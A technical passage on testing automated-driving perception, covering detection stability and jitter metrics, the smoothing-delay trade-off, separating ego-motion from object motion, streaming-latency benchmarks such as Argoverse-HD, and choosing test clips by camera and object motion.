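- Box jitter is any change in a box's position or size that the object's movement, or the camera's, doesn't explain.

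Counting label flips would have exposed the unstable classification before the Tempe crash.

A further measure combines all objects in a clip. Tung, Goel and colleagues (2022), in *Why Accuracy Is Not Enough*, take each pair of neighbouring frames and consider only the objects present in both. Their consistency score is the share of these objects that the detector either finds in both frames or misses in both:

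- C = (N − M₁ − M₂) / N

N is the number of objects present in both frames, M₁ the number the detector finds only in the first frame, and M₂ the number it finds only in the second. If two people appear in both frames, and the detector finds one of them in both but the other only in the first, C is (2 − 1 − 0)/2 = 0.5. The score for a clip is the average of C over all pairs of neighbouring frames.

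These measures separate detectors A, B and C, which each found the pedestrian in six of ten frames, a tenth of a second apart. The last row adds a detector that never outputs anything:

| Detector | Recall | Interruptions | Mean continuous detection | Longest interruption | Consistency C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (flickers) | 0.6 | 4 | 0.12 s | 0.1 s | 11% |
| B (one long gap) | 0.6 | 1 | 0.3 s | 0.4 s | 78% |
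| C (detects her late) | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 s | none | 89% |
| No output | 0 | 0 | none | none | 100% |

No single column is enough to measure stability. Detector B, with its long gap, gets a far better consistency score than detector A, which flickers, and the same is true of the scores for neighbouring video frames. Detector C has no interruption because it misses the pedestrian only before its first detection. A tester therefore also has to record how long the system takes to detect an object after the object comes into view.

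Tung and colleagues measured four common detectors on videos from the Multiple Object Tracking Challenge and found consistency between 83.2% and 97.1%. At 30 frames per second, even 97.1% consistency means that an object appears in or vanishes from the output about 0.9 times per second on average. At 83.2%, this happens about five times per second.

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Rethinking Temporal Object Detection from Robotic Perspectives*, developed similar measures that need no labels, which makes them usable on any recording. They link the detections with a tracker, then calculate the share of frames across all tracks that are misses and the share of tracks with at least one miss. They also add up the lengths of tracks shorter than 3 or 10 frames, since a brief detection is often false. However, an error by the tracker can look like instability in the detector, and an object that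 the detector never finds has no track, so it doesn't affect the scores.

### Box jitter

Small changes in a box can matter even when the detector finds the object in every frame. Suppose a system estimates distance from the height of a box. For a camera with focal length f, in pixels, and an object of true height H, the estimate is:

- Z = f × H / h

Here h is the height of the box in pixels and Z is the distance. If a pedestrian 1.8 metres tall stands 30 metres ahead of a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, her box is 60 pixels high. Suppose the detector mistakenly draws the next box 62 pixels high. If only the height changes, the IoU with the correct box is 60/62, or 0.97, which is above any usual threshold. But the estimated distance falls to 1,800/62 = 29.03 metres. At 10 frames per second, that fall of 0.97 metres between frames gives an estimated closing speed of 9.7 metres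 per second before any filtering, although neither the car nor the pedestrian has moved.

The same error of two pixels does more damage at greater distances:

| True distance | Correct box height | IoU | Change in estimated distance | Apparent closing speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 m | 120 px | 0.98 | 0.25 m | 2.5 m/s |
| 30 m | 60 px | 0.97 | 0.97 m | 9.7 m/s |
| 60 m | 30 px | 0.94 | 3.75 m | 37.5 m/s |

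For small errors in the height of a bounding box, the estimated distance changes by approximately Z² × Δh / (f × H), where Z is the distance, Δh is the height error in pixels, f is the focal length in pixels and H is the object's real height. The distance error therefore grows with the square of the distance, while IoU barely changes. A frame in which the box is two pixels too tall also has the same IoU whether the error occurs in every frame or every other frame, but only the alternating error produces a false speed that keeps changing.

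To measure jitter, a tester has to separate it from real movement. One way is to compute the second difference, x(t+1) − 2x(t) + x(t−1), which is zero for anything that moves at constant speed. In the example, the estimated distances are 30, 29.03 and 30 metres if the box returns to its correct height in the third frame. The second difference is then 1.94 metres, which at 10 frames per second implies an acceleration of 194 m/s², about twenty times gravity and more than any pedestrian or car can reach. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Video Diffusion Models for Hand Motion Reconstruction* (2026) measures jitter as the average size of this second difference. Chen and colleagues instead use a Fourier transform to split the movement of each box into slow and fast components, and they treat the fast components as jitter.

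Both methods need an unbroken series of detections, which can distort the result. *Uncovering the Blind Spots of OKS-mAP* (2026), a paper on estimating the positions of people's joints, measures how far each joint deviates from a version of its path smoothed over five frames. It keeps only stretches of at least ten consecutive matched frames. This rule removed 94% to 95% of all stretches, and the rest covered about 53% of the annotated frames. A jitter score can therefore leave out the people the system tracks worst, so a tester should report how much of the clip the score covers.

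Frame rate also matters, because an object moves farther between frames at a lower rate. The tracker in *MotionSync* (2026) originally rejected a match between a track and a detection if the object appeared to jump sideways by more than a fixed number of metres. Its developers had set this limit on data at 10 frames per second. On nuScenes data at 2 frames per second, the same manoeuvre produces five times the displacement between frames, and the tracker scored 8.5 to 9.8 points below a comparable one on a standard tracking measure. A limit that scaled with speed and elapsed time removed the deficit. The paper only infers that the frame rate caused the problem, because it didn't test the same recordings at several frame rates. Still, a jitter limit in metres or pixels per frame needs to be stated with its frame rate.

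### Stability scores for 3D detectors

A 3D box has more properties that can jitter than a box in an image. *Towards Stable 3D Object Detection* (Wang, Meng and colleagues, 2024) introduced a Stability Index that covers the detector's confidence and the box's position, size and heading. Jitter in any of these can mislead a planner. If the heading of a parked car swings by a few degrees, for example, a prediction module may predict that the car is about to pull out. Wang and colleagues used the index to compare detectors on the Waymo Open Dataset, and proposed training a detector to give consistent predictions for the same object at different times and after artificial changes to the data.

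*DetAny4D* (2025) reports both the average precision of 3D boxes and their variance over time. Its detector, which processes a stream of video frames, had 10% to 30% less variance than leading single-frame 3D detectors and competitive precision on individual frames. Listing both scores in the same table lets readers check whether the steadier boxes are less accurate.

Occupancy networks, which mark the occupied parts of the surrounding space instead of drawing boxes, also flicker. *Deflickering Vision-Based Occupancy Networks through Lightweight Spatio-Temporal Correlation* (2025) describes a five-frame clip in which roadside plants partly hide a pedestrian. A single-frame network lost the pedestrian in frames 7 and 9, and a network with access to earlier frames did so in frame 8. With the researchers' module added, the single-frame network detected the pedestrian in all five frames. This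 is one selected example, but it shows that access to earlier frames doesn't by itself prevent flicker.

### Stable but wrong

The detector that outputs nothing scored 100% for consistency in the table above, and Tung and colleagues use the same case to show that their measure doesn't capture accuracy. The other measures have the same weakness. A segmentation network that labels every pixel "road" gets an mTC of 1 on any video, and a detector that labels every pedestrian a lamp post never flips a label. Testers should therefore report an accuracy score with every stability score, preferably from the same clip.

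The problem becomes practical when engineers train a network to be stable. In 2021, Varghese, Gujamagadi and colleagues, in *An Unsupervised Temporal Consistency (TC) Loss*, continued the training of two segmentation networks with a penalty for inconsistent labels. The total penalty was (1 − α) times the usual penalty for wrong labels plus α times the new one. On Cityscapes, both networks became more stable and less accurate, while on synthetic video both scores rose:

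| Network and data | mIoU before | mIoU after | mTC before | mTC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRNetv2, Cityscapes | 74.07% | 72.74% | 64.05% | 68.30% |
| DeepLabv3+, Cityscapes | 69.06% | 62.20% | 65.08% | 67.86% |
| HRNetv2, synthetic | 50.66% | 51.32% | 76.04% | 76.38% |
| DeepLabv3+, synthetic | 52.26% | 54.45% | 83.16% | 83.37% |

The paper's summary describes the loss of accuracy on Cityscapes as slight, but DeepLabv3+ lost almost 7 points of mIoU while gaining less than 3 points of mTC. The two Cityscapes scores also come from different data, since mIoU was measured on separate labelled images and mTC on unlabelled video. Only the synthetic data had labelled video, so the two scores cover the same frames only on that data.

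A steady error can still be preferable to an unsteady one if a later stage can correct it. *3D Point Tracking with State Space Models* (2026) compared two networks that estimate depth. One had a constant bias, and the other was more accurate at long range but flickered on nearby scenes. The tracker learned to compensate for the bias and did better with the steadier network, scoring 0.248 against 0.224, even with an added step to reduce the other network's flicker. That advantage depends on the bias staying the same, and a later stage can't correct for a pedestrian the system fails to detect.

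### Smoothing and delay

The easiest way to make outputs steadier is to average them over time, which also makes the system slower to react. A simple filter mixes each new measurement z(t) with the previous smoothed value s(t−1):

- s(t) = α × z(t) + (1 − α) × s(t−1)

Here α lies between 0 and 1 and sets the weight of the new measurement. After a single wrong frame, the error in the output is α times the original error. If the true distance changes steadily, however, the smoothed distance lags behind it by (1 − α)/α frames. These are the results for the 62-pixel box at 30 metres, and for an object that really does approach at 10 metres per second, with 10 frames per second in both cases:

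| α | False closing speed after one wrong box | Lag behind a real approach |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no smoothing) | 9.7 m/s | none |
| 0.5 | 4.8 m/s | 0.1 s, or 1 m |
| 0.2 | 1.9 m/s | 0.4 s, or 4 m |

With the strongest smoothing, the system reports the approaching object as 4 metres farther away than it is. A tracker that also estimates speed can avoid this lag while the speed is constant, but it still needs several frames to detect that a pedestrian has started walking.

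Filters for whole objects involve the same trade-off. Chen and colleagues suppress every track until it has lasted ten frames, which removes many brief false detections but also delays the report of a new pedestrian by ten frames, or one second at 10 frames per second.

When an object disappears from the detections, smoothing has the opposite effect and keeps it in the output. *Albireo* (2026), a system for detecting objects in video on small devices, uses a predicted box for a known object that the detector misses, for at most two consecutive detector runs. In trials, limits of 5 or 8 frames lowered accuracy, because outdated boxes stayed in the output. The best limit depends on how long the detector's misses usually last and how quickly real objects leave the scene.

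A smoothing filter can increase jitter if it is applied to the wrong coordinates. *Uncovering the Blind Spots of OKS-mAP* applied the same filter in two ways. Smoothing the joint positions in pixels reduced jitter without lowering average precision, but smoothing them relative to the box around the person increased jitter because the size of the box fluctuated from frame to frame. The median fluctuation was about 1%, and it exceeded 8% in one frame out of twenty.

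Stability scores usually rise with smoothing and don't account for the delay it adds. A segmentation network that only carried its old labels forward along the optical flow would have a perfect mTC but would never label a pedestrian who stepped into view. A tester therefore also has to measure how long the system takes to report a new object, to drop one that has left and to follow a change of speed.

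### Accuracy and consistency in a 2026 study

Some methods improve both scores. Varghese, Roß and colleagues (2026), in *Spatio-Temporal Attention for Consistent Video Semantic Segmentation in Automated Driving*, modified two families of segmentation networks, SegFormer and UMixFormer. These networks divide an image into patches and use a mechanism called attention to combine information from the patches most relevant to each other. The modified version also draws on the two previous frames, with weights of 0.8 and 0.64 relative to the current one. It uses no optical flow. The researchers tested a small (B0) and a large (B3) network from each family on Cityscapes and on BDD100k, a large collection of American driving videos:

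| Network and data | mIoU before | mIoU after | mTC before | mTC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SegFormer B0, Cityscapes | 72.81% | 74.31% | 75.72% | 77.08% |
| SegFormer B3, Cityscapes | 80.55% | 81.93% | 76.05% | 77.37% |
| UMixFormer B0, Cityscapes | 75.12% | 76.00% | 80.91% | 81.38% |
| UMixFormer B3, Cityscapes | 82.45% | 83.82% | 82.06% | 84.67% |
| SegFormer B0, BDD100k | 51.40% | 51.64% | 71.40% | 80.60% |
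| SegFormer B3, BDD100k | 59.79% | 61.55% | 84.74% | 88.28% |
| UMixFormer B0, BDD100k | 54.31% | 55.38% | 74.62% | 77.41% |
| UMixFormer B3, BDD100k | 61.88% | 62.90% | 86.45% | 89.63% |

Both scores rose in all eight cases, but the size of the gain in one had little relation to the size of the gain in the other. The small SegFormer on BDD100k had the largest gain in mTC, 9.2 points, and the smallest gain in mIoU, 0.24 points. A tester who looked only at single images would have seen almost no difference between its two versions.

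The table also shows why mTC values from different datasets aren't comparable. The large SegFormer is far less accurate on BDD100k than on Cityscapes, yet its mTC is almost 9 points higher on BDD100k. One likely reason is that BDD100k has 30 frames per second and Cityscapes has 17, so neighbouring frames differ less in BDD100k.

When the researchers varied the number of frames for the small UMixFormer on Cityscapes, both scores peaked at three frames (the current one and the two before it), which span about 0.18 seconds. Four or five frames gave the same or slightly worse results, which Varghese and colleagues attribute to objects having moved too far for the older frames to be useful. The change also reduced the number of frames the networks could process per second by 15% to 17%. For the small SegFormer, that means about 41 milliseconds per frame instead of 35.

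The gains in mIoU suggest that the networks didn't become steadier merely by repeating old labels, since outdated labels would usually lower accuracy on the current frame. But mIoU pools all pixels of a class, and a pedestrian who has just come into view accounts for few of those pixels. Neither score shows whether the modified networks take longer to label such a pedestrian.

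## What should a test ask about motion relative to the scene?

When a car drives, even stationary objects such as lamp posts and parked cars move in its camera image. A perception system has to work out how much of this movement comes from its own vehicle and how much from other road users. Stability scores don't measure whether it gets this right. A detector can draw a steady box around a parked car in every frame while the tracker wrongly reports that the car is pulling out.

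### How a moving camera moves the image

The standard equations for the image velocity of a stationary point go back to the British scientist Christopher Longuet-Higgins, as *Robust Frame-to-Frame Camera Rotation Estimation in Crowded Scenes* (2023) notes. They have one part for the camera's translation and one for its rotation. Apart from the choice of letters, *The Right Spin* (2022) gives them in this form:

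- horizontal velocity = (−f·Tx + x·Tz) / Z + [ x·y·ωx / f − (f + x²/f)·ωy + y·ωz ]
- vertical velocity = (−f·Ty + y·Tz) / Z + [ (f + y²/f)·ωx − x·y·ωy / f − x·ωz ]

The point's position in pixels is x to the right of the image centre and y below it. Z is its distance ahead in metres, and f is the focal length in pixels. The camera moves at Tx to the right, Ty downwards and Tz forwards, and it rotates about the same three axes at ωx, ωy and ωz. The car turns by rotating about the vertical axis, so ωy is the yaw rate.

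Only the translation part contains Z, so it shrinks with distance, while the rotation part in square brackets is the same for near and far points. *ParaScale* (2026) derives both parts from the velocity of a stationary point P relative to the camera, which is −T − ω × P. Translation moves every point by the same number of metres, which looks smaller from farther away. Rotation moves farther points by more metres, which exactly cancels the effect of distance.

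Suppose a car drives straight ahead at 15 metres per second with a camera whose focal length is 1,000 pixels. A lamp post 30 metres ahead and 3 metres to the right appears 100 pixels right of the image centre and moves outwards at 100 × 15 / 30 = 50 pixels per second. A post at the same place in the image but 60 metres ahead moves at only 25 pixels per second. If the car also turns at one degree per second, both posts shift by about another 17.5 pixels per second.

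Speed in the image is therefore a poor guide to what is moving. These objects are all 30 metres ahead of the same car, which is driving straight:

| Object | Its own movement | Horizontal speed in the image |
|---|---|---|
| Lamp post, 3 m to the right | None | 50 px/s |
| Pedestrian, straight ahead | Walks right at 1.4 m/s | 47 px/s |
| Pedestrian, 3 m to the right | Walks left at 1.4 m/s | 3 px/s |
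| Motorcycle, 3 m to the right | Rides ahead at 15 m/s | 0 px/s |

The car would hit the pedestrian who barely moves in the image. She starts 3 metres from the car's centre line and will have walked 2.8 metres towards it when the car reaches her in two seconds. Aircraft on a collision course appear similarly still when viewed from each other.

The direction of image flow is sometimes a better guide than its speed to whether an object is moving. If a camera only translates, the direction of the background's flow at each pixel doesn't depend on distance, as *It's Moving!* (2016) explains. For a car driving straight ahead, the background flows outwards from the centre of the image, and anything that flows another way is moving. If the camera also rotates, the direction does depend on distance, so the paper's method first estimates the flow caused by rotation and subtracts it. Direction can't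 show that a car in the same lane is moving, because the car flows along the same outward lines as the road around it. Only its distance and the rate at which that distance changes can show this.

A single camera also cannot determine speeds in metres per second by itself. *Dimensions of Motion* (2021) points out that a fast camera in a large scene produces the same flow as a slow camera in a proportionally smaller one. The system therefore needs another measurement, such as the car's speed from its wheels or a distance from lidar, and so does the tester's reference.

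### From relative velocity to velocity over the ground

Once a system has an object's position and velocity relative to the car, it can recover the object's velocity over the ground by adding back what the car's own movement took away:

- v(object) = v(relative) + v(ego) + ω × p

Here p is the object's position relative to the car and ω is the car's angular velocity. If the car turns right at yaw rate ω on a flat road, the last term adds ω times the object's distance ahead of the car to the object's sideways speed.

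A vehicle is driving straight ahead at 15 m/s, and a car is parked 30 metres in front of it. The gap shrinks by 15 metres every second, so the parked car's velocity relative to the vehicle is −15 m/s. Adding the vehicle's own velocity of +15 m/s gives zero, so the system should report the parked car as stationary.

Now suppose that the yaw-rate sensor reads one degree per second although the vehicle isn't turning. One degree is 0.0175 radians, so the correction adds 0.0175 × 30 = 0.52 metres per second, and the parked car seems to slide sideways. The same error has a larger effect on distant objects:

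| Distance ahead | False sideways speed | False movement predicted over 2 s |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 0.17 m/s | 0.3 m |
| 30 m | 0.52 m/s | 1.0 m |
| 60 m | 1.05 m/s | 2.1 m |
| 100 m | 1.75 m/s | 3.5 m |

When a system places each detection on a map before calculating speeds, an error in its estimate of its own vehicle's heading can make stationary objects appear to move. If that estimate drifts by one degree every second, a car parked at the roadside 60 metres away appears to move sideways at about one metre per second. A prediction module would then expect the car to move two metres sideways within two seconds, which could put it in the lane.

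An error in the vehicle's own speed produces a different pattern. If the speed reading is 2% too high, every stationary object seems to move forwards at 0.3 m/s, whatever its distance. A tester can use these patterns to locate a fault. If all parked cars seem to drift the same way, and the distant ones drift faster, the yaw rate is the likely cause. If only one parked car seems to move, the fault is probably in its detection or track.

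Multi-frame models use the same correction internally. *Towards Latency-aware 3D Streaming Perception for Autonomous Driving* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) updates each object's stored position by applying the vehicle's change of pose and then adding the object's velocity multiplied by the elapsed time. An error in either step puts the older information in the wrong place.

### Six questions for a test

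*A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (Hoss et al.) distinguishes uncertainty about an object's state, existence and class. Motion mostly concerns the first two, which a test can cover with six questions. The thresholds below are illustrative. In a real test, they should come from the errors the planner can tolerate, and a tester can write them as formal rules for a computer to check.

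| Question | Example of a criterion | Scene that exposes failure |
|---|---|---|
| Is the object moving, or only the camera? | No parked car within 50 m has a reported speed above 0.5 m/s for longer than 0.3 s | A bend lined with parked cars |
| Are its speed and direction right? | From 0.5 s after first detection, the velocity error stays below 0.5 m/s | A cyclist crosses while the car turns |
| Does it persist when hidden and return as the same object? | After up to 3 s out of sight, it has its old identity within 0.2 s of reappearing | A pedestrian walks behind a parked van |
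| Do fixed things stay fixed on the map? | The reported position of a pole varies by less than 0.3 m | The car approaches a traffic sign while turning |
| Is its path physically possible? | No car accelerates or corners at more than 10 m/s² | Two cars pass close to each other |
| How soon after it becomes visible is it reported? | The planner receives it within 0.4 s | A child steps out between parked cars |

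A test has to count both stationary objects reported as moving and moving objects reported as stationary, because a system can avoid one error by making more of the other. If yaw-rate errors make parked cars appear to move at 0.5 m/s, engineers can raise the system's motion threshold to 1 m/s, so that it treats anything slower as stationary. But a parked car that pulls out, accelerating at 1 m/s², then moves for a second and covers half a metre before the system treats it as moving. With a threshold of 0.5 m/s, it would have covered about 13 centimetres.

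A test should measure velocity error as the length of the difference between the estimated and true velocity vectors, because an estimate can have the right speed but the wrong direction. If a cyclist rides parallel to the lane at 5 m/s and the estimated direction is 10 degrees off, the system gives her a false sideways speed of 0.87 m/s, which adds up to 1.7 metres of false sideways movement over two seconds.

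Averaging velocity error over all objects can hide large errors on the moving ones. Suppose 90 of 100 objects are parked and the other ten move at 5 m/s. A tracker that reports zero speed for everything has a mean velocity error of 0.5 m/s, so a tester should score moving and stationary objects separately.

The reference also limits how small an error the test can detect. If hand-drawn boxes have a random position error of 5 centimetres, a speed calculated from two boxes a tenth of a second apart has an error of about 0.7 m/s. Using boxes one second apart reduces the error to about 0.07 m/s, but then the reference no longer shows brief changes in speed. For strict limits on speed error, the tester can equip a target vehicle with a precise positioning receiver.

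**Persistence through occlusion.** A pedestrian who walks behind a five-metre van at 1.4 m/s stays out of sight for about 3.6 seconds if the camera isn't moving. The tracker can extend her path at her last known speed, but if that speed was off by 0.2 m/s, the predicted position is off by 0.7 metres when she reappears. If the tracker fails to link the new detection to the old track, it starts a new one without any history and needs several frames to detect that she is walking. So the test should check her identity, position and speed when she reappears.

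One such clip isn't enough, because a tracker that always assumes constant speed would pass it. In other clips, the pedestrian should stop behind the van, turn back, or get into it and stay there. In the last case, the system should eventually drop her. The tester also has to decide in advance how long the system should keep reporting a person whom no sensor can detect.

HOTA, a widely used tracking score, partly measures whether a tracker keeps identities correct. *Understanding Dynamic Scenes at Gigapixel Scale* (2026) describes it as the geometric mean of a detection score and a score for linking detections to the right identity. A detection score of 0.8 and a linking score of 0.5 give a HOTA of √0.4, or about 0.63. But most frames don't show a pedestrian reappearing after being hidden, so a tester who cares about these reappearances should score them separately.

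To check that a fixed object such as a pole stays in one place on the map, the tester converts every detection of it into map coordinates and measures how far the results spread. A heading error of one degree moves a pole by 0.52 metres when it is 30 metres away but by only 0.17 metres at 10 metres, so the pole seems to creep across the map as the car approaches. To tell whether the detector or the car's own positioning is responsible, the tester can repeat the conversion using the car's position and heading from a more accurate instrument. Checking that the pole is in the right place requires a surveyed position, because detections can agree closely with each other and still be wrong.

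A test should ask whether each tracked path is physically possible. Tyres on a dry road allow a car to brake or corner at roughly 10 m/s² at most. If a track shows a car at 15 m/s whose direction turns by 60 degrees per second, its sideways acceleration is about 16 m/s², so the track must be wrong. If the tracker swaps the identities of two cars 3 metres apart between frames a tenth of a second apart, each seems to jump at 30 m/s. Box jitter can also produce impossible accelerations. These checks need no labels, so a tester can run them on every recorded kilometre, but they miss errors that are physically possible, such as a smooth track in the wrong lane.

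A test should measure the time from when a stated share of an object, such as half, becomes visible until the system first reports it. Suppose a child steps out just after a frame is taken, the camera takes ten frames per second, the tracker requires three detections before it reports an object, and processing takes 0.1 seconds. The first frame showing the child comes 0.1 seconds after she steps out, and the next two take another 0.2 seconds. With processing, the report reaches the planner after 0.4 seconds, in which time a car at 15 m/s covers 6 metres. The distance at which an object first appears also matters. According to Hoss and colleagues, the UN regulation on automated lane keeping includes tests with small targets, such as pedestrians and motorcycles, near the edges of the required field of view.

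### Streaming perception

Most benchmarks leave out processing time. *SPARK* (2026), a paper on perception for autonomous racing, notes that nuScenes doesn't measure detection latency. An ordinary test compares the output for a frame with the scene at the moment the camera captured that frame, as if the computation took no time.

Li, Wang and Ramanan (2020), in *Towards Streaming Perception*, proposed comparing each output with the world at the time the output is available. Their benchmark plays a recording in real time and checks the system's latest output whenever a new frame arrives, even if the system is still working on an earlier one:

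- φ(t) = the number of the latest output that was ready before time t
- streaming score = L( y(tᵢ), ŷ(φ(tᵢ)) ), computed over all frames i

Here y(tᵢ) is the true state of the scene when frame i arrives, ŷ is the system's output, and L is any single-frame score. When L is average precision, the result is called streaming AP, or sAP.

Suppose a detector needs 100 milliseconds per frame, and a car 100 pixels wide crosses the image at 200 pixels per second. When the output is ready, the car has moved 20 pixels, so even a box that fit the processed frame perfectly has an IoU of 80/120, or 0.67. The planner uses this box until the next output arrives 100 milliseconds later. By then the car has moved 40 pixels and the IoU has fallen to 60/140, or 0.43. The age of an output in use can therefore reach twice the processing time, as Peng and colleagues point out.

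The delay causes a larger error in the image when the vehicle is turning. With the camera from the earlier example, turning at 20 degrees per second shifts everything near the centre of the image by about 350 pixels per second. A delay of 100 milliseconds reduces the IoU for a stationary pedestrian 40 pixels wide to 5/75, or 0.07. A 3D system can correct for this shift if it is given the vehicle's rotation, but a detector that receives only images has to infer the rotation.

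To run their benchmark, Li and colleagues added boxes at 30 frames per second to an existing set of driving videos from two US cities, and named the result Argoverse-HD. The validation part has 24 videos with about 15,000 frames. These are the main results on a single graphics processor, with AP averaged over IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95:

| System | Time per frame | AP |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate detector, ordinary scoring | 700 ms | 38.0 |
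| Same detector, streaming | 700 ms | 6.2 |
| Fast detector on small images, streaming | 36 ms | 5.5 |
| Medium detector, streaming | 57 ms | 12.0 |
| Medium detector that sometimes waits for a new frame | 57 ms | 13.0 |
| Same, plus forecasting | 57 ms | 16.7 |
| Same, with larger images | 93 ms | 17.8 |

The accurate detector lost more than four fifths of its score because its results were between 0.7 and 1.4 seconds old. The fast detector kept up better but missed too many objects. The best detector was between the two in speed and accuracy, and a slower, more accurate version became worthwhile once forecasting compensated for part of the delay. A Kalman filter made the forecasts by estimating each box's speed from past detections and moving the box forward to the current time. Simulating unlimited graphics processors raised the score only to 20.3, so more processors would not have closed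 the gap.

Waiting for a newer frame can give the benchmark a more recent result. The medium detector takes about 1.7 frame intervals, so it finishes frame 0 shortly before frame 2 arrives. If it starts on frame 1 immediately, it finishes at 3.4 intervals, and the benchmark first uses that result at frame 4, when it is three frames old. If it waits for frame 2, it finishes at 3.7 intervals, and the benchmark still first uses the result at frame 4, when it is only two frames old.

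A streaming score depends on the computer, so a tester has to state which one ran the test. Computing the score also requires dense labels. Li and colleagues found that they could replace human labels with the output of a slow, accurate detector that processed every frame without a time limit. The absolute scores changed, but scores from the two kinds of labels had a correlation of 0.99. The detector's labels are therefore good enough for ranking other detectors, though a test that uses them can't catch a missed object if the slow detector missed it too.

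Like ordinary AP, streaming AP ignores the order of the frames. If a system reports a pedestrian half a second late and then detects her for the next nine and a half seconds, its recall for her is still 95%. A low score also doesn't show whether the detector was inaccurate or slow. A tester should therefore report ordinary AP and the time until first detection alongside streaming AP.

### Predicting the present

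Later systems mostly try to predict the scene as it will be when the computation ends. In *Real-time Object Detection for Streaming Perception*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2022) started with YOLOX, a detector that takes 18 milliseconds per frame. At 30 frames per second, its output is always ready before the next frame arrives, so the benchmark compares it with that next frame. They therefore gave the network the previous and current frames and trained it on the boxes of the next one. On Argoverse-HD, streaming AP rose from 31.2 to 36.1, compared with 38.3 for the unmodified detector under ordinary scoring. Adding a Kalman filter instead gave 35.5, so most of the gain came from forecasting itself rather than from training the network to forecast.

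Yang and colleagues also changed the apparent speed of the recordings. They simulated a frozen scene by repeating a frame and double speed by skipping frames:

| Model | Frozen scene | Normal speed | Double speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No prediction | 38.3 | 31.2 | 24.9 |
| Simple predictor | 36.4 | 34.2 | 31.3 |
| Full model | 38.3 | 36.1 | 33.3 |

The simple predictor did better than the unmodified detector whenever something moved, but lost 1.9 points when nothing did, because it predicted movement that wasn't there. A test with only moving traffic would have missed this fault.

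Processing time also varies from frame to frame. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Transtreaming*, measured processing times of 15 to 31 milliseconds for the same detector on the same computer. Their model predicts several future moments at once and outputs the one closest to the actual time. It scored 38.2 on Argoverse-HD, compared with 37.8 for DAMO-StreamNet, an earlier predictor. When they multiplied all delays by 16 on one computer, the small version of their model scored 10.8 and its two competitors scored 9.8 and 8.8. Prediction therefore helped little once the delays became long.

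Busy scenes can make the delay longer. *ADPerf* (2025) measured an average of 116 milliseconds for 3D obstacle detection in Apollo, an open-source driving system, on ten nuScenes scenes. A car at 15 m/s travels 1.7 metres in that time. In both Apollo and Autoware, detection time rose with the number of detected objects, so a test on quiet streets will underestimate the delay in heavy traffic.

Researchers have since applied the idea to other tasks. *4DSegStreamer* (2025) lists several studies of streaming detection with lidar, as well as ASAP, a benchmark for 3D detection with cameras. Peng and colleagues built a 3D benchmark from nuScenes with 12 labelled frames per second and varying intervals between input frames. The camera-based detector BEVFormer had an mAP of 0.310 on a fast graphics processor and 0.074 on an older one that processed only one frame every three seconds. For tracking,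 *Understanding Dynamic Scenes at Gigapixel Scale* proposes a streaming version of HOTA for very large drone images, which can take seconds to process.

Sen, Cottereau and colleagues (2026), in *Bend the Clock*, studied event cameras, whose pixels report changes in brightness individually instead of delivering whole images. These sensors react within microseconds, but the detectors that process their data still take tens of milliseconds. The researchers compared the output of a standard detector, RVT, with the scene 33 milliseconds later, and then did the same for their own predictive version, ChronoFuse:

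| Recordings | RVT, no delay | RVT, 33 ms later | ChronoFuse, 33 ms later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 47.4 | 43.2 | 46.2 |
| Drones | 46.8 | 26.9 | 45.0 |
| Birds and insects | 38.4 | 1.9 | 21.0 |

The average for driving combines very different results for slow and fast objects. When Sen and colleagues sorted the objects into three equal groups by how far they moved relative to the size of their boxes, RVT lost 0.5 points on the slowest third and 10.1 on the fastest. Their test is somewhat easier than the original streaming benchmark because it scores each output once, after a fixed delay, and ignores how much older the output becomes before the next one replaces it.

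A closed-loop test on a real road needs no special score for delay, because the car keeps moving while the system computes. *DrivingBench* (2026) let general-purpose AI models drive a Toyota Corolla by sending it motion commands. With Astra, the fastest model tested, the car typically travelled about 4 metres between capturing the last image the model received and accepting the model's command. These models are far slower than a dedicated perception system, taking a median of 5 to 22 seconds from one tool call to the next motion command.

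### Choosing sequences that cover motion

A large collection of clips can still lack whole types of motion. Gao, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Monocular Dynamic View Synthesis*, found an extreme case in a neighbouring field, where networks learn to render a moving scene from new viewpoints. They measured each video by the average ratio of camera movement to scene movement:

- Ω = mean of ( distance the camera moves / distance a scene point moves ), from one frame to the next

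In four common datasets, the ratio was between 1.3 and 15. Of the 23 sequences that earlier studies had used for numerical comparisons, 22 switched cameras from frame to frame, and the other showed a nearly still scene. Gao and colleagues made their own recordings with one smoothly moving phone. The ratio for these was 0.2, and existing methods did clearly worse on them.

For driving, this ratio is a useful first check but leaves out direction. If the camera car drives at 15 m/s, a car that keeps pace beside it and an oncoming car at the same speed both have a ratio of 1. Their speeds relative to the camera are 0 and 30 m/s. A tester should therefore choose clips by combinations of camera and object motion:

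| Camera | Object | Faults the clip can expose |
|---|---|---|
| Stationary | Stationary | False movement from the detector, tracker or predictor |
| Stationary | Starts or stops | Slow reaction, without interference from ego-motion |
| Drives straight | Stationary | Errors in the vehicle's own speed |
| Turns | Stationary | Errors in yaw rate or timing, especially at long range |
| Drives straight | Keeps pace alongside | Treating an object that is still in the image as stationary or as distant background |
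| Drives straight | Crosses on a collision course | Missing an object that hardly shifts in the image |
| Turns | Crosses | Confusing the object's movement with the camera's |
| Brakes | Brakes equally hard ahead | Missing a change of speed because the gap stays constant |

Braking also tilts the camera. Suppose a system estimates distance from the point where an object meets the road, with the camera 1.5 metres above the ground and the same focal length of 1,000 pixels. At 30 metres, that point is 50 pixels below the horizon. If the car brakes for the object and its nose dips by one degree, the point moves up by about 17.5 pixels, and a system that ignores the tilt estimates a distance of 46 metres.

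Tests should also cover a range of speeds. Sen and colleagues sped up their drone recordings by up to four times. ChronoFuse, trained only at normal speed, fell from 44.9 to 5.6 points, while a version trained on all four speeds scored 23.2 at the highest speed. A tester can easily create faster clips by skipping frames, but this speeds up pedestrians along with the car and leaves out the motion blur that a camera would record at the higher speed, so at least some of the fast clips need to be real recordings.

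Testers should report results for each combination separately. If 95% of the clips show straight driving past parked cars, a system can fail every clip with a turn or a crossing cyclist and still pass 95% of the test.

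## How can requirements over time be written so that a computer can check them?

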